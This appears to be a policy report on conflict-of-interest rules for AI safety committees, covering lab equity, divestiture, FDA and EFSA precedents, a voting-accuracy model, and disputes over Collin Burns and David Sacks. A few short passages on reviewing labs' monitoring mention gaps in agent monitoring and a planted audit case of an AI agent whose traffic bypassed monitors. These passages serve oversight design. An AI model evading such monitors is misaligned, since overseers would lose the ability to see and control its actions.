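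Coxon gave up his Anthropic grant but still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If he sat on a safety committee, he could gain or lose money from a decision about either company. He had also warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A lab would probably argue that he had made up his mind about its models, even if he had no money at stake in them.

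Our engineer forfeits about $83,000 for every month left on her grant when she resigns. The total is more than seven years' pay at the top of the General Schedule. If she waits another six months to resign, she keeps $500,000 more. A public body might therefore have to wait for experts to finish vesting, and by then some of them will have received new grants.

Continued vesting avoids this loss but keeps her dependent on the lab. In her first year on the committee, she would receive $1 million of shares, about five times the General Schedule's 2025 maximum salary of $195,200. Even if she sold each batch immediately, the value of later batches would still depend on the lab's share price. The lab could also stop the vesting if its exit agreement with her allowed it.

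Section 209, the federal ban on outside pay for government work, doesn't clearly prevent an engineer's lab shares from vesting while she works for the government. Under the Justice Department's opinion on borrowed managers, shares may keep vesting if the company granted them earlier for private-sector work. The ban also doesn't apply to special government employees. But a payment that is legal under section 209 can still create a conflict under section 208, because the engineer has a financial interest in the lab that is paying her.

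If the lab accelerated her vesting, she would have $4 million of shares at once instead of $2.5 million, and if she could sell them, she would no longer need anything from the lab. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Boeing's payments to five employees who were leaving for government jobs didn't break the ban on outside pay, because Boeing had paid them before they joined the government. A lab could probably accelerate an engineer's grant on the same basis.

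A lab that chose to give a departing engineer $1.5 million through accelerated vesting would be doing her a large favour, and it might do so only for people it expected to be friendly. The federal two-year recusal for special payments from a former employer addresses this problem. A legislature could require that any accelerated vesting be offered under a standing policy to everyone who leaves for public service, adopted before the lab knew who would apply. The lab then could not choose which of its staff benefited, although it would still be helping its own former employees to join the committee.

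### Ian Hogarth's fixed-price sale

The British government found a way to deal with private shares before they are sold. Ian Hogarth had invested in several AI companies when he became chair of its AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists the safeguards he agreed with the department's most senior civil servant.

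Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and also in Faculty, a British AI company outside the taskforce's scope. He sold them at their June 2023 value, not their value at the time of sale, so he would gain nothing from any later rise, including one caused by the taskforce's decisions.

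He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image-generation models, but arranged not to profit personally from them. The declaration doesn't explain how the arrangement works, so it is hard to judge whether he could still influence the shares or choose who received the money.

Hogarth also agreed not to share confidential information with his outside interests and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial stake. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but stepped aside from its decisions to make or sell investments in companies within the institute's scope. He also gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, except for stakes he held as a minority passive investor in a fund. That exception could leave him with some exposure to AI companies, though with much less control over it.

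His case is encouraging for owners of private shares because the conflict can shrink before they find a buyer. But he was an investor who chaired a public body, and a former lab employee voting on whether to release a model may face stricter limits on selling shares. The committee's decision could also change the lab's value much more.

A fixed price can also cost the seller a lot. An engineer with $2.5 million of Anthropic shares at the April 2026 tender price of $25.91 would have had about 96,500 shares, worth about $8 million at the November offer price of $83. If she had joined a committee in April and sold in November under Hogarth's terms, she would have received $2.5 million and someone else would have kept the other $5.5 million.

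To remove the conflict fully, the price must also protect her from a fall in the equity's value. If she receives the lower of the appointment-day price and the sale price, she can't profit from approving a model but can still lose money by blocking one. The Hogarth declaration covers gains after his appointment but not losses. A statute for a committee with a veto should guarantee the full price in advance, whatever happens to the company.

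Somebody has to provide that guarantee, because an outside investor would pay April's price for shares that had tripled but not for shares that had halved. A rule could require the lab to buy the shares at an independent valuation, with no right to refuse or to reduce the payment after an unwelcome vote. A public body could also guarantee the price, but it would lose $1 million on our engineer's vested shares if they fell by 40 per cent before it could sell them. It would have a financial interest in the lab while it held the shares, so it should hold them in a separate fund with no role in reviewing models.

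### Promising to give the money away

Some lab shareholders have promised to donate most of their wealth, which raises the question of whether a pledge could replace a sale. One Anthropic co-founder pledged 80 per cent of her equity in the company, but the pledge wasn't legally binding and didn't cover her equity in OpenAI.

A non-binding pledge leaves the conflict in place because the owner can change her mind. Even if our engineer intended to honour the pledge, she would keep $500,000 of her vested shares for herself. A 10 per cent fall in the price would cost her $50,000 and the charity $200,000. She might care about the charity's loss as much as her own, particularly if she had founded it or expected to work there.

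An irrevocable gift of all the shares is much stronger. She would usually owe no capital gains tax on them, which could make a gift attractive to people who can't get a certificate of divestiture. But the lab's transfer restrictions could delay the gift, and a charity that receives locked-up shares may have to hold them for months too. If she sits on the charity's board or advises it on how to spend the money, her decisions on the committee could still increase the amount available for her preferred causes, so the gift should go to a charity she doesn't control.

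### What happens to the $4 million grant

The table uses the original example, in which the share price hasn't changed since the grant. It shows what the engineer would have before tax and what she would lose if a committee decision reduced the lab's share price by 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | What she has | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeits unvested shares and keeps the rest | $2.5 million in lab shares | $250,000 |
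| Forfeits unvested shares and sells the rest | $2.5 million in cash | None |
| Forfeits unvested shares and puts the rest in a trust that can't sell them | $2.5 million in lab shares | $250,000 |
| Sells vested shares while the others keep vesting | $2.5 million in cash and $1.5 million in shares to come | $150,000 |
| Receives all the shares early and sells them | $4 million in cash | None |
| Forfeits unvested shares and has a guaranteed price for the rest | $2.5 million in cash, payable later | None |
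| Has a guaranteed price for the whole grant | $4 million in cash, payable later | None |

The guaranteed price protects her from a loss only if the buyer can pay. If the buyer is the lab and blocking a model could bankrupt it, she still has a reason to approve the model. The lab could put the money in an independent account on the day she joins the committee, which would also stop it from delaying payment after a dispute.

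Buying out the whole grant is the most generous option for her, but somebody has to pay $1.5 million for shares she would otherwise have lost, which is 15 per cent of the US testing centre's current $10 million annual budget. Guaranteeing only the vested shares is cheaper and easier to defend, because she already owns them and the buyer receives something of value.

For a listed lab, the simplest arrangement is for the expert to forfeit her unvested shares, sell the rest as the lock-up ends, and stay out of that lab's cases until she has sold them all. This works at a public body that also reviews other labs' models. On a committee inside Anthropic, she would have nothing to do while she waited, so either the company would have to release her shares from the lock-up early or the legislature would have to arrange a guaranteed price for them before she took her seat.

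## When exclusion leaves a committee without enough expertise

Some experts can't sell their lab shares in time to join a committee, and others won't want to. How much a committee loses under a strict rule depends on who replaces them. The FDA's advisory committees offer the best test, because in 2007 Congress limited how many members with conflicts of interest the agency could admit, then removed the limit five years later.

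### The cap on FDA waivers

The 2007 law let the FDA grant a waiver only if the member's expertise was essential to the committee, and it capped the number of waivers each year. In 2010 the cap was about 13 per cent of the members taking part in meetings. Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012) gives a cap of 11.5 per cent for 2012, when Congress removed the limit amid concern that empty seats could slow drug approvals.

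FDA officials blamed conflict-of-interest rules for their recruitment problems. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, told Congress in July 2011 that the FDA had delayed some meetings after financial checks ruled out the people it had chosen. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (2011) replied that the FDA was granting waivers to fewer than 5 per cent of members, so it could have admitted many more experts with industry ties if it needed them. The group also cited a survey of 2,914 academic researchers in which almost half had no relationship with industry.

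The vacancy rates below come from the group's letter, Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, and two FDA reports to Congress: FDA (2017) and *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*.

| Fiscal year | Was there a cap? | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yes | 35% |
| 2009 | Yes | 33% |
| 2011 | Yes | 23% |
| 2012 | Yes | Up to 24% |
| 2016 | No | 11% |
| 2023 | No | 21% |
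| 2024 | No | 28% |

Vacancies fell by about a third while the cap was in force. They fell further after Congress removed it, but extra waivers can't explain that, because the FDA granted only eight in 2016, to less than 1 per cent of participants. By 2024 more seats were empty than in the cap's last two years, but the agency also held half as many meetings as in 2016, so it had less reason to fill them. The cap probably made little difference to vacancies. The 2007 law that imposed it also introduced the annual reports, so they give no earlier vacancy rate for comparison.

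The unused waivers don't fully refute Woodcock's point. A waiver covers a particular meeting, and an agency may not want to fill a vacant standing seat with someone who needs a new waiver every few months. The FDA also has to publish the financial interests of anyone who gets one, which may put people off.

Better evidence comes from the FDA's records of why people it contacted about a meeting didn't take part. In 2016 it contacted 1,770 people and lost 91 to conflicts of interest and 638 to other reasons. In 2024 it contacted 762 and lost 49 to conflicts and 264 to other reasons. Conflicts accounted for about one in eight of the people lost in 2016 and one in six in 2024. The true share may be higher, since some people probably decline before anyone examines their finances.

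These averages hide large differences between fields. The FDA contacted 34 people for a May 2016 meeting of its circulatory devices panel and ruled out 14 because of conflicts. Its committee on obstetric, reproductive and urologic drugs had seven of its 12 seats empty in September 2024 and had received one nomination all year. Looser conflict rules might help the devices panel, but they would do little for a committee that receives so few nominations.

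Since 2009, the FDA has kept out nearly everyone who would need a waiver, and by 2016 it had filled 89 per cent of its committee seats. But the federal rules are narrower than a flat ban on lab ties would be. Committees can also lose expertise even when their seats are filled, and Cooper and Golec found that the FDA's committees became less expert on average after the 2007 law.

### Whether equally expert replacements existed

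The FDA hired the consultancy Eastern Research Group to find out whether it could replace advisory committee members who had conflicts of interest. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 members on their years of experience, years of clinical work, publications and citations. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and averaged the four.

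The 32 members with waivers had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the other 92. At the sample average, that gap is equivalent to about 260 publications or nearly 14 years of experience. This fits the "shared pool" dilemma described in *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005), in which companies and regulators want the same scientists. But the score measures general eminence, and a famous cardiologist may know little about the drug under review.

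The consultants then looked for people to replace 17 members who had waivers, from the four meetings with the most waivers. In about 88 hours of searching databases and websites, they found 70 candidates, whose average score of 0.54 was higher than that of the members they would replace. The FDA checked the candidates' published papers for conflicts and found that 32 had declared a direct financial tie and 30 had stated that they had none. For the other eight, the papers showed indirect funding or gave no information.

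Both sides in the waiver debate used these results. Ackerley and colleagues called the prospect of a conflict-free committee "speculative" and expected recruitment and screening to cost much more, but gave no dollar figure. Six public interest groups told the FDA that it could easily find experts without ties, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). One of them, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, counted nearly two candidates without ties for every seat in its own analysis, *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts*, and estimated that one official could replace a committee's conflicted members in a week.

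The search itself was cheap. Even at $200 an hour, the 88 hours it took would cost $17,600, or about $1,000 per seat. That figure excludes the FDA's conflict checks and the work of persuading people to serve. The consultants never contacted the candidates, so nobody knows how many would have said yes.

The conflict checks were also unreliable. When the FDA ran the same search on the 17 members with waivers, who all had known conflicts, three had published statements that they had none. For the other 14, the search found a direct tie, indirect funding or no information. Of the 70 candidates, 40 fell into those groups. If the search missed conflicts at the same rate among the candidates, about 49 of them had a conflict (40 × 17/14) and about 21 did not. Those 21 would still be enough to fill the 17 seats, though not in every field.

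Five of the seven biostatisticians said they had no conflicts, compared with two of the 12 pharmacologists and one of the six endocrinologists. Conflicts may also vary by specialty in AI, where a statistician can work almost anywhere but someone who has trained a frontier model has nearly always worked for a lab.

A legislature could commission a similar search for AI experts before writing its rule. The researchers would have to contact the candidates and couldn't rely on publications, because many lab engineers publish little. They should also look beyond the usual networks. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2008 that the FDA had found candidates through official notices, brochures at meetings and word of mouth, and word of mouth tends to turn up people much like the existing members.

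### Europe's food safety panels

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, adopted a two-year cooling-off rule for its expert panels in June 2017. The European Parliament had asked for such a rule four years in a row. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), EFSA's executives had worried that comprehensive rules would be "too impactful".

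The rule doesn't seem to have reduced the number of applicants. More than 1,500 scientists answered EFSA's call in 2023 and it appointed 180, which is over eight applicants per seat. Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA appoints 180 new experts to scientific panels for 5-year term* reports 40 per cent more candidates than in 2017. In an earlier round, covered by Just Food, 874 people applied for 191 seats, or fewer than five per seat. But EFSA also lengthened its terms from three years to five, which may have affected how many people applied, and the totals don't show whether enough applicants had the rarest skills.

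EFSA can recruit experts from public institutions more easily than an AI committee could. It generally treats work for these institutions as compatible with a panel seat, and 38 per cent of its new experts came from government or public research institutes. Governments employ many toxicologists and plant scientists who have never worked for a food company, but few people who understand how to train or monitor a frontier model.

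Critics say the rule is also weaker than it sounds. EFSA announced that the rule covered people who had received research funding from organisations in its field, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) called the announcement misleading. According to the French publication Inf'OGM, the two-year wait applies only if private money exceeds 25 per cent of the research budget the expert manages. A scientist with a €1 million budget could therefore take €250,000 from companies and join at once. The campaign group Testbiotech argues in *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* that developers of genetically engineered plants have gained considerable influence over EFSA's assessments.

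EFSA's record therefore shows that an agency can impose a partial ban and still attract plenty of applicants. Campaigners wanted EFSA to copy the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017) presents as proof that a stricter system works. EFSA does apply a stricter rule to panel chairs and vice-chairs, for whom a December 2023 board paper sets a five-year wait. A safety committee could do the same, since its chair doesn't need to be its leading technical expert.

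### A model of the trade-off

None of this evidence measures how much worse an AI committee's decisions would be without experts with lab ties. A simple model can at least show what the answer depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that members make mistakes independently.

Suppose five members decide by majority vote whether a model is safe to release, and each is right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is:

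10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five members without lab ties are each right 65 per cent of the time, their majority is right 76 per cent of the time. For five experts with lab ties who are each right 85 per cent of the time, that figure is 97 per cent. Adding seats is a poor substitute for skill, because a committee would need nearly 40 of the members without ties to match the five experts.

Now suppose that the tied experts share a bias that makes them all wrongly approve some fraction b of unsafe models, and that they judge the remaining unsafe models as well as before. When a model is unsafe, their majority is then right about 97 × (1 − b) per cent of the time. This falls below the untied members' 76 per cent once b exceeds about 21 per cent, so above that level the committee catches more unsafe models by excluding the tied experts.

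That threshold leaves out mistakes on safe models, which the untied members would wrongly block 24 per cent of the time. If those mistakes count too, the experts can be more biased before excluding them becomes the better choice. The table assumes that one model in ten is unsafe.

| Harm from approving an unsafe model, compared with blocking a safe one | Exclusion is better once b exceeds |
|---|---|
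| The same | Never |
| 10 times as much | 41% |
| 100 times as much | 23% |

People who expect a bad release to be catastrophic should therefore use a threshold close to 21 per cent. People who think mistaken delays are also harmful should tolerate more bias to get the expertise.

Nobody has measured b for AI experts. The studies of FDA votes can't be used to calculate it, because they estimate how far a tie shifts one person's vote, while b depends on how often all the experts make the same mistake. b could be large if they all learned the same approach to safety at the same lab.

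Hearing from tied experts who don't vote might also make untied members more accurate. If the testimony raises each member's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, the majority's accuracy rises from 76 to 90 per cent, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap to 97 per cent.

Biased testimony would reduce the gain. Suppose the witnesses have the same blind spot as the experts in the model, and their reassurance lowers each member's accuracy on the affected AI models to 40 per cent. The majority would then be right about those AI models only 32 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of catching an unsafe AI model under four arrangements, including one where two tied experts vote alongside three untied members.

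| Share of unsafe models affected by the bias | Five tied experts | Two tied, three untied | Five untied, with witnesses | Five untied, no witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 88% | 90% | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 82% | 84% | 76% |
| 20% | 78% | 76% | 78% | 76% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 76% |

With these numbers, witnesses are worth having until b reaches about 23 per cent. Using witnesses works slightly better than giving tied experts two votes, but that advantage depends on how much the members learn from the testimony. If testimony raised the members' accuracy only to 70 per cent, the majority would be right 84 per cent of the time even with no bias.

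A committee that relies on witnesses also has to check their ties. EFSA collects declarations of interest from the experts it calls to hearings but doesn't screen them, according to Inf'OGM. If a safety committee did the same, the people it had excluded from voting could influence the result as witnesses, with less scrutiny than before.

Assuming that members make independent mistakes overstates the accuracy of both groups. If all five untied members relied on one briefing and always voted the same way, their majority would be right 65 per cent of the time, no better than a single member. Experts who always agreed would be right 85 per cent of the time before accounting for any bias. The threshold for exclusion would then be about 24 per cent, so the comparison hardly changes even though both committees are much less accurate.

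### Which tasks need recent lab experience

The gap between 65 and 85 per cent will be large for some questions and close to zero for others.

The loss of expertise is probably largest when a committee has to judge training methods. Suppose a lab reports that its model used to help people write malicious software and that further training fixed the problem. The training may have made the model refuse all such requests, or only requests worded like the ones in the test. A reviewer who has trained similar models would ask which examples the lab used and whether they included any of the test questions. Outsiders rarely get to learn this, even at Britain's AI Security Institute.

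Reviewing a lab's internal monitoring also takes inside knowledge. An experienced reviewer would ask for a list of every way an AI agent can act inside the company and compare it with what the monitors cover. An outsider can also find the gaps, as METR did at Anthropic, but needs more time.

Test results can mislead people who haven't run similar tests recently. A low score on a test of hacking ability may mean that the model can't hack, or that the testers gave it too little time and the wrong tools. People can learn to tell the difference by working at an outside evaluator, so the committee needs recent testing experience, but not necessarily from a lab.

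Much of the remaining work doesn't require a background in frontier AI. A microbiologist can judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. A statistician can point out that a safeguard with no failures in 50 test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 6 per cent. An auditor can check whether the lab ran every test its own policy requires. Lab experience also doesn't give anyone special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

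A statute could therefore name the skill needed for each seat. On a committee of nine, perhaps two or three seats would need recent experience with frontier models. A strict rule would do little harm when filling the others, some of which may attract many candidates. When the FDA set up a committee on digital health, it received 300 nominations, judged 47 of the nominees qualified and willing, and filled all nine seats.

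The tasks overlap, though. The statistician may not realise that the 50 runs used an easy version of the test, and the microbiologist may not know that a user could get better answers by connecting the model to other software. If only one member understands such things, the committee depends heavily on her, and nobody else can tell when she is wrong.

### Signs that a rule is too strict

A legislature can't tell whether a committee's members are right 65 or 85 per cent of the time, so it has to look for indirect signs that an exclusion rule has left the committee with too little competence.

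Unfilled seats are the easiest sign to spot, but the FDA's experience suggests that the vacancy rate means little without the reasons behind it. A public committee should record how long each seat has been empty and why each candidate dropped out. If the seat for a monitoring specialist stays empty after two open searches, and lab ties ruled out most of the qualified candidates, the rule is probably too strict for that seat. If the candidates turned it down because of the pay, loosening the rule won't help. For licensed evaluators, the equivalent sign is a lab that can't find an eligible firm with the right staff.

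A committee may also fill every seat and still rely on the developer's explanations. Its staff could mark each technical claim that members accepted without checking. Every committee will accept some claims on trust, but it should worry if those claims decided the result.

A more direct test would be to slip an old case with a known flaw, such as an AI agent whose traffic bypassed the monitors, into the committee's work and count how many members ask about the flaw. This would give the legislature a rough estimate of the members' accuracy, which is an assumption in the voting model. The test matters most for a committee inside a developer, because such a committee may get all its briefings from the company.

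The third sign is that the committee's staff can't reproduce the lab's tests. They could rerun a few important ones from the written instructions and compare the results. A failure doesn't prove the staff lack skill, because the lab may have given vague instructions or withheld access to the model. The committee could ask a former lab engineer who has no vote to try the same tests with the same access. If she succeeds, the staff probably lack expertise. If she fails too, the committee needs better access, and admitting lab shareholders wouldn't solve the problem.

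If only one seat requires the missing skill, the legislature can loosen the rule for that seat alone. For example, it might shorten the entry cooling-off period for a monitoring specialist from 12 months to six while still requiring her to sell her shares.

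## Who decides which ties disqualify an expert

If a statute allows exceptions, someone has to decide which experts get them. That person can influence a committee's decisions without choosing any of its members.

Suppose 16 qualified people apply for five seats. Twelve have lab ties and four don't, and half of each group tend to be cautious about releasing models. If a lottery fills the seats from all 16, cautious members have an even chance of forming a majority. Now suppose that before the lottery, an official excuses the ties of the six lenient candidates who have them and disqualifies the six cautious ones. The official could give a plausible reason for each decision, but only two cautious candidates would remain in the pool of ten, too few to form a majority.

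### How Collin Burns lost the top post

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, the US testing centre. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. One said some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice beforehand.

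Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, which Hansen cites. In a post that Slashdot quotes, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said Burns moved across the country for the job and gave up valuable Anthropic stock. Ball didn't say how much the stock was worth.

The Commerce Department described the episode differently. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a scientist and former Energy Department official. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed that claim. According to ABC News, the Associated Press later described him as a director whom the government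 hired and then fired within days. Both accounts could be partly right, since new hires often spend their first week onboarding.

A conflict-of-interest rule could have kept Burns out fairly. The Center for AI Policy's first bill would have barred him from the post for three years, and the federal impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of cases involving Anthropic for one year. Both rules would have applied before he gave up his stock and moved house.

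Which lab an expert came from also seems to have mattered. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The centre kept Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, as its head of AI safety. The comparison is imperfect, because Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and did not run the centre.

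The best argument for replacing Burns is that a director who couldn't work on Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models that most worried the government that spring, would have left some of his most important decisions to a deputy. But The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) notes that no detailed public explanation was given for his departure, so nobody outside the government can tell whether this was the reason.

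### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and crypto until March 2026. He got two conflict-of-interest waivers, one in March 2025 for his crypto investments and one that June for his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the first waiver for Sacks. The Lever quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In federal ethics law, these are matters such as regulations that affect a whole industry, not cases about named companies. The waiver therefore let Sacks help shape crypto policy but would not have covered a decision about a single firm. A safety committee member who reviewed one lab's model would need a broader waiver.

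Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings before he received it, and at least $85 million of those holdings belonged to him, Fortune (2025) reports. His lawyers later said that he had met the deadlines in his ethics agreements, and they denied that he had influenced government purchasing, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*.

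Critics focused on the investments Sacks kept. The New York Times found that he still held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. The number of stakes is a poor measure of their value, and "ties to AI" could describe most software companies. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, objected to how the White House had reached its decision, telling NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis (Michigan Public, 2025). Democrats in Congress also asked whether he had worked more than the 130 days allowed to a special government employee (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

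Burns reportedly gave up his lab equity but still lost his post, while Sacks kept some AI investments and received permission to work on AI policy. Sacks advised on policy, whereas Burns would have overseen the testing of individual models. Even so, the size of their financial interests didn't determine who could serve.

Losing a formal post doesn't always end a person's influence. In March 2026, Sacks became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Three months later, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Transformer attributes that decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, and reports that CAISI's tests had little effect on it. A strict conflict rule for a safety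 committee would achieve little if people outside the committee could settle the result in private. The statute should at least require members to record any contact with the White House or a lab about a pending review.

### Grant holders and vaccine advisers

Two disputes outside AI show how officials can use conflict rules to change who sits on a scientific committee.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred holders of the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He exempted state, tribal and local government agencies. He said members of three committees had received $77 million in EPA grants over three years, and argued that advisers should not depend on the agency they advise. That argument has some merit, because a scientist may not want to annoy the agency that pays for her laboratory. But the directive did not bar scientists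 funded by the companies the EPA regulates, who might profit directly from weaker rules.

GAO reported in 2019 that the share of members from universities had fallen by more than 20 percentage points on two EPA committees. Pruitt's directive can't explain all of the drop, because he had declined to renew several members of one committee before he issued it.

In 2020, a federal judge in New York struck down the directive in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. The same year, the appeals court in Washington held in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* that the EPA had not properly explained why it was abandoning its old policy of letting grant holders serve and managing their conflicts case by case. Neither court said that an agency could never exclude grant holders.

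The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports complaints that one of President Biden's senior technology advisers and the staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. An official could respond by barring anyone whose research the investor had funded. That rule could remove many academics and independent evaluators from a safety committee but still allow people who own shares in other labs to serve.

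On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines for Americans, saying that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued it. He had earlier claimed that 97 per cent of its members had conflicts. That figure came from a 2009 inspector general's report on several committees, and it was the share of disclosure forms with at least one omission, not the share of members with conflicts.

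Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that August that about 5 per cent of the committee's members had a declared conflict in 2024, down from 43 per cent in 2000. At 5 per cent, a committee of 17 would have about one conflicted member. Members may not have declared every conflict, but Kennedy could have checked each member's finances before dismissing anyone. His department also said that, without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. That reason would apply whether or not the members had conflicts.

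Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. Reuters reported that two of them had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Testifying for people who are suing a drug company is also a tie, and it may bias an expert against the company.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each safeguard would have changed the result.

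| Safeguard | Burns's removal | Sacks's waivers | EPA grant ban | Vaccine dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute lists the disqualifying ties | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Ethics officer outside the appointing chain | Perhaps | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |
| Published reasons | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Equal treatment of similar ties | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Court review | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, after more than two years | Too slow for the first meeting |

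A statutory list helps only if officials can't add to it. A closed list that left out research grants would have stopped Pruitt's directive. Burns could also have used a closed list to check whether he was eligible before he left Anthropic. But the White House could still have removed him without mentioning a conflict, and Kennedy could have said he simply wanted new advisers. A list therefore needs a companion rule that lets officials dismiss a member mid-term only for stated causes, such as neglecting her duties or hiding a tie. Congress's power to protect senior federal officials this way is contested, so it may be easier to protect members of a state body.

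Sacks's case shows why the person who grants waivers should not work for the person who wants them. Warrington and Sacks both worked for the president. Under federal rules, officials must, where practicable, consult the Office of Government Ethics before granting a waiver, but The Lever notes that Trump had fired the Office's director a month earlier. An outside ethics officer would need a fixed term, a separate budget and protection from dismissal by anyone whose appointments she reviews. She might still have approved Sacks's waivers, perhaps with stricter conditions.

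When a committee sits inside a developer, the company itself may control who is appointed. It could reject a former employee who had criticised it, claiming she was biased, but excuse a friendlier one who still owned shares. The company's lawyers therefore shouldn't decide which ties disqualify an expert, and a state agency would have to employ the ethics officer who does. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That body would have the same problem if the labs helped choose the people who ruled on conflicts of interest.

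Publishing reasons seems to do little by itself. The White House posted Sacks's crypto waiver on its website, and he kept his job for another year. Pruitt and Kennedy both explained themselves publicly. Published reasons are more useful when a court can test them, as one did with the EPA directive. They should also cover each person separately, which would have been difficult for Kennedy if most of the 17 had no conflict to describe. To protect a rejected candidate's privacy, the committee could publish only the type of tie and a range for its value.

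Equal treatment means that ties of the same kind and size lead to the same decision, whichever lab they involve. An ethics officer could test a decision by replacing "Anthropic" with "OpenAI" in the file and asking whether the result would change. She would also have to check whom a rule affects in practice, because a neutrally worded rule can still single out one lab. For example, a ban on anyone who has owned shares in a listed AI developer would cover former Anthropic employees with stock, but not former OpenAI employees with stock until OpenAI goes public.

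Courts are better at reversing exclusions than waivers, because a rejected scientist has lost something and can usually sue, while a waiver seldom harms any one identifiable person enough for that person to sue. A statute could let a lab challenge a reviewer who owns shares in its rival, though labs might use such challenges to delay reviews they expect to lose.

Courts may also rule too late. The new vaccine committee met 16 days after Kennedy dismissed the old one, and a replacement AI safety committee could approve several models before a judge ruled. A small tribunal that had to decide within two weeks would be more useful, particularly if members kept their seats until it decided.

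### What to leave to the appointing official

No list can cover every tie. A legislature might not think to include a seat like the one Christiano once held on the body that oversees Anthropic. A lab might also fund a candidate's charity or promise to buy her start-up. Someone has to be able to act on such ties when they turn up, because amending the statute could take years.

Elected governments also have a legitimate interest in who runs a public body. The Commerce Secretary may want a director he trusts, or one with more experience managing scientists. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, which is a good reason to prefer him to a younger researcher. Voters can hold a politician responsible for that choice more easily than they can hold an ethics officer they have never heard of.

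A statute can let the appointing official choose the expert while an ethics officer rules on conflicts of interest. The ethics officer would decide who is eligible before anyone resigns from a lab or sells shares, and the official could then pick any eligible candidate. He could prefer Fall to Burns, but he couldn't cite a conflict of interest as the reason or reopen the question of Burns's eligibility after Burns had moved across the country.

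The appointing official could still pack a committee with lenient people who have no disqualifying ties. Dividing the appointments among several officials would make that harder, as would choosing each model's reviewers at random from the eligible pool. An official who wanted to disqualify someone over a tie that the statute doesn't list could ask the ethics officer to approve the exclusion. The new ground should then apply to everyone with a similar tie, including members the official wants to keep.
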